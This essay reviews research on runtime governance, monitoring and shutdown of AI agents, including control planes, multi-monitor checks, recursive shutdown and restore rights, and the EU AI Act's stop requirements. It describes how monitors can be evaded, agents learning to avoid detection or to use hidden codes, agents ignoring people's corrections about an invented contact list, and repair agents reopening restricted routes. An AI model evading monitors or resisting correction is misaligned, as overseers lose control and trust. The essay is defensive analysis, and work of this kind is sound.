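*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates deciding whether an agent may take an action from enforcing that decision. The reasoning plane decides, and the other four planes enforce the decision by controlling the network, the agent's credentials, the machine it runs on and the data it can read. Because the reasoning plane has a record of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and everyone who delegated the task, it can block a harmful combination of permitted steps, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider.

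The reasoning plane can also pause an action, narrow the agent's permissions or ask a person to decide. In Tallam's banking example, a person must approve every transfer in advance because nobody can silently reverse it. Whether an action needs approval depends on its effect rather than its name, so an agent that needs approval for large refunds can't avoid it by issuing several small credits.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, splits the decision to allow an agent's action between several monitors and a decision manager. Programs called adapters connect the agent's tools to the monitors, and each monitor receives only the information it needs. The decision manager combines the monitors' verdicts and tells the adapter whether to allow the action. The adapter can prevent an action only if it holds the request until the decision arrives, though an adapter that just records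 actions can support an alarm afterwards.

Reid and colleagues address agents that start other agents. If the company stops a supervising agent, its sub-agents may keep running without anyone's knowledge. Under recursive shutdown, the supervisor signals its sub-agents to stop when it shuts down. Each agent also has a time limit, so an orphaned agent eventually stops by itself. The platform caps the number of sub-agents and the resources they can use.

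| Design | Main assumptions | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam | The agent's software allows checks at every stage, and the reasoning plane is trustworthy | The core that makes decisions, with a simulated agent and simulated enforcement |
| Ferrando | Every action passes through an adapter that can hold it, and the monitors receive sufficient information | Small tests with scripted requests, and four runs with a language model |
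| Reid and colleagues | One organisation controls all the agents | No results reported for the shutdown controls |

Tallam's core calculated permissions correctly for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so the core would add almost no delay, though enforcement in a full system would take more time. The tests didn't measure how well the design protects a working agent from attack. Tallam expects checks to be most valuable when the agent forms its plan, but most agent software allows them just before a tool call, and little of it allows them during planning.

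The reasoning plane is also a single point of failure. Tallam acknowledges that an attacker who controlled it would control every decision. The four enforcing components wouldn't stop the attacker, because they carry out decisions without reviewing them. In STAR and SIFT, by contrast, an order to replace a unit needed agreement among several copies of the component that issued it. Tallam relies on tamper-evident records kept outside the reasoning plane, which can expose a wrong decision afterwards but can't block it.

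Ferrando's main experiment shows why one monitor may not be enough. Its agent repairs computer systems and sends reports. One monitor checks that the agent has recent approval and a recent backup before each repair. The other checks where a report is going and whether it contains a secret key. Six of the 34 scripted requests were unsafe. All six went through without monitors, two with either monitor alone, and none with both. The monitors blocked no safe requests.

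These numbers come from requests that Ferrando constructed to test particular rules, so they don't predict performance on real tasks. Both monitors were ordinary programs rather than language models. In a second experiment, the monitor made mistakes when its input was incomplete. Without the label linking an approval to its incident, it let the agent use approval for one incident to send a report about another. When it couldn't see approvals at all, it blocked both legitimate reports.

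Ferrando also proves that blocking prevents every unsafe effect if every action passes through a checkpoint, a mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe request, and any rejection or failure blocks the action. The system must also handle checks and actions one at a time. Suppose the payment agent has €10,000 left in its daily limit and requests two payments of €6,000 at once. If the monitor checks both before either goes through, it can approve both even though their total exceeds the limit.

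Recursive shutdown fails if the supervising agent crashes before it sends the shutdown signal. Time limits solve this problem only if something outside the agents enforces them. They should also apply to the whole task. Otherwise, each agent with a ten-minute limit could start another after nine minutes, and the work would never end.

Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, argues for combining these roles in a single layer that would monitor the agent, detect failures, intervene and start recovery while the agent is running. Cruz argues that external diagnosis often comes too late, after earlier mistakes have affected later steps. This is a good reason to put quick checks close to the agent, as in the engine controller's first two levels. But the proposed layer also has to reduce cost and delay, so its designers may have to trade those goals against safety. A fault in the layer could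 also disable detection and recovery together. Cruz describes two early systems but doesn't compare the integrated layer with a divided design.

### Shared blind spots

The analogy with hardware is weakest when one language model monitors another. Two processors of the same type rarely burn out at the same moment, but two models with similar training may misread the same invoice in the same way. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time.

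That figure doesn't say how often both models are wrong, but it is a strong reason not to treat their misses as independent.

Using models from different companies may not be enough. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which agents from several companies organised an event together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. The agents treated the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

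A monitor therefore needs evidence that the agent didn't produce. For the payment agent, this could be the bank's record of a transfer and an account number that the supplier confirmed by phone. A fixed rule, such as a ban on payments to unconfirmed accounts, is less flexible than a language model but much easier to test. Simplex similarly pairs a complex controller with a simple one that is easier to test.

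### Errors that vary and agents that adapt

A computer can often distinguish a transient fault from a permanent one by retrying the operation. This works poorly for an agent, because the same model may handle the same task correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Rabanser and colleagues score this consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

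Suppose a model pays the wrong account in 2% of its attempts to process a particular invoice. If the incident team reruns the invoice ten times, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that all ten payments are correct, even though nothing has changed. The team would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error again.

The 2% failure rate is also less stable than a transistor's. It could rise sharply if an invoice were worded differently, and an attacker can search for wording that causes a failure. A coverage figure measured on last month's invoices may therefore be of little use after the company changes its model or its suppliers.

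Unlike a broken adder circuit, an AI agent can also adapt to its monitor. If developers reward a model for avoiding alarms during training, it may learn to behave better or to avoid detection. Reid and colleagues warn that pressure from monitoring could lead agents to communicate in hidden codes. They recommend keeping monitors' scores and the content of messages between agents out of training. That may not remove the pressure completely, because developers who keep the model version with the fewest alarms are also selecting for any behavior that avoids alarms, including evasion.

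For all these reasons, a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation.

### When a repair defeats a restriction

Redundant paths make a service more fault-tolerant but harder to restrict, because the service needs only one working path, while a restriction must hold on every path. Suppose messages can take three independent paths, each of which works 95% of the time. All three fail together in about one case in 8,000. If someone tries to block the messages, and the block on each path also works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all three blocks hold in only 86% of cases.

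*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) illustrates the conflict with a group of delivery agents. Planners supply routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents restore broken communication links. At first every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Later the checkers begin to save verified routes, and the repair agents learn to replace failed links. The next time the supervisor closes the region, a checker sends a saved route over a repaired link, and deliveries continue even though no agent has exceeded its permissions.

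A repair agent can't tell a link that the supervisor cut on purpose from any other broken link. Han and Boyle therefore propose that whoever currently holds authority must approve each repair, and that the repair must keep existing restrictions in force. Repair agents could propose changes, but only a supervisory process they can't modify could carry out those changes.

They also define when a restriction is good enough. If Risk(*J*) is the worst-case probability that the forbidden effect still occurs under restriction *J*, and Service(*J*) is the amount of useful work that continues, *J* is acceptable when

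Risk(*J*) ≤ ε and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*

The supervisor sets the maximum risk, ε, and the minimum service, *u*. The table uses invented figures, with a maximum risk of 1% and a minimum service of 90% of normal deliveries elsewhere.

| Restriction | Risk | Service | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, before the agents save them | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after the agents save them | 40% | 95% | No |
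| Require a current permit for each dispatch | 0.8% | 92% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | No |

The permit works because it controls the final step, which every delivery needs no matter how the agents obtained the route. The payment gateway has the same advantage. Han and Boyle argue that a supervisor should introduce and test such a control before the old one stops working. The timing is difficult because deliveries look normal until someone tries to close a region. They suggest writing down each restriction's assumptions and the changes that should trigger a new test, such as a new link or a new delegation of authority.

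The proposal is a research agenda, and Han and Boyle haven't tested it. Requiring approval for every repair could delay recovery. If a link fails at night and the approver takes an hour, a region that should be open loses an hour of deliveries. Operators could approve some repairs in advance, such as replacing a crashed server with one that has the same permissions, but they would first have to show that these repairs can't reopen a forbidden path.

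### Separate rights to restrict and restore

As with older systems, a safe restart usually needs more evidence than a stop. Han and Boyle propose, as a starting point for debate, separating the right to restrict a group of agents from the right to restore it. Restrictions approved in advance for a specific risk would take effect immediately, and someone would review them afterwards. Restoring the group would require new evidence and independent approval. Approvals issued before the restriction would no longer count, so the dispatchers couldn't use them to resume work.

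For the payment agent, either monitor could stop payments immediately. The finance director and the head of security might both have to approve a restart, after seeing evidence that the repair had worked. The team that is falling behind on payments wouldn't decide alone.

The main objection is delay. If false alarms stop the agent twice a month and each restart takes six hours to approve, the agent is unavailable about 1.6% of the time. If each approval takes three days, that rises to about 20%. Suppliers would have good reason to complain, and staff might start paying invoices by hand without the usual checks. An attacker could also cause long interruptions by triggering alarms.

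Restarting automatically after a fixed time would shorten the interruptions, but the fault might still be there. Narrower stops seem better. The company could block payments to new accounts and continue to pay established suppliers, unless the evidence casts doubt on those payments too. It also needs an approver on call and a limit on each approver's workload. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting known bad cases among the real ones to check that tired reviewers still catch them.

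*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses an escalator's emergency button to illustrate two ways a right to stop can fail. The first is that anyone may press the button, and an unnecessary stop can injure riders. The second is that giving many people the right to stop a system doesn't ensure that any of them will use it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button; he died ten days later.

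Monitoring and shutdown roles are harder to divide across several companies, because no single company controls every agent. Han and Boyle leave open how restrictions that each cover part of the system could together control the whole.

### Who must be able to stop an AI system?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

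Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. So the provider must supply the means to stop the system, and the deployer must give named people the power to use it. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article specifies who may approve a restart.

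These duties don't apply yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't require its owner to have a stop button.

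Perez argues that laws on stopping AI focus too much on installing a switch, and that they also need to specify who may use it, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

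Perez also had two language models from different developers classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic, informational and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The two models may make the same errors, and neither these incidents nor the news reports of cloud outages can show how often protection works.

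The authority to stop an AI system can exist without a precise way to use it, as happened in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

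Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it. Regulators and independent evaluators would get the evidence they need, and authorities could order an emergency stop by infrastructure providers, possibly including the cloud company whose computers run the agent. This could help when an agent's owner is unreachable or has lost control of it. But a cloud company usually has little evidence about what a customer's agent is doing, and switching off the wrong machines could interrupt a hospital's or a bank's work. The proposal therefore includes fallbacks that don't depend on AI.
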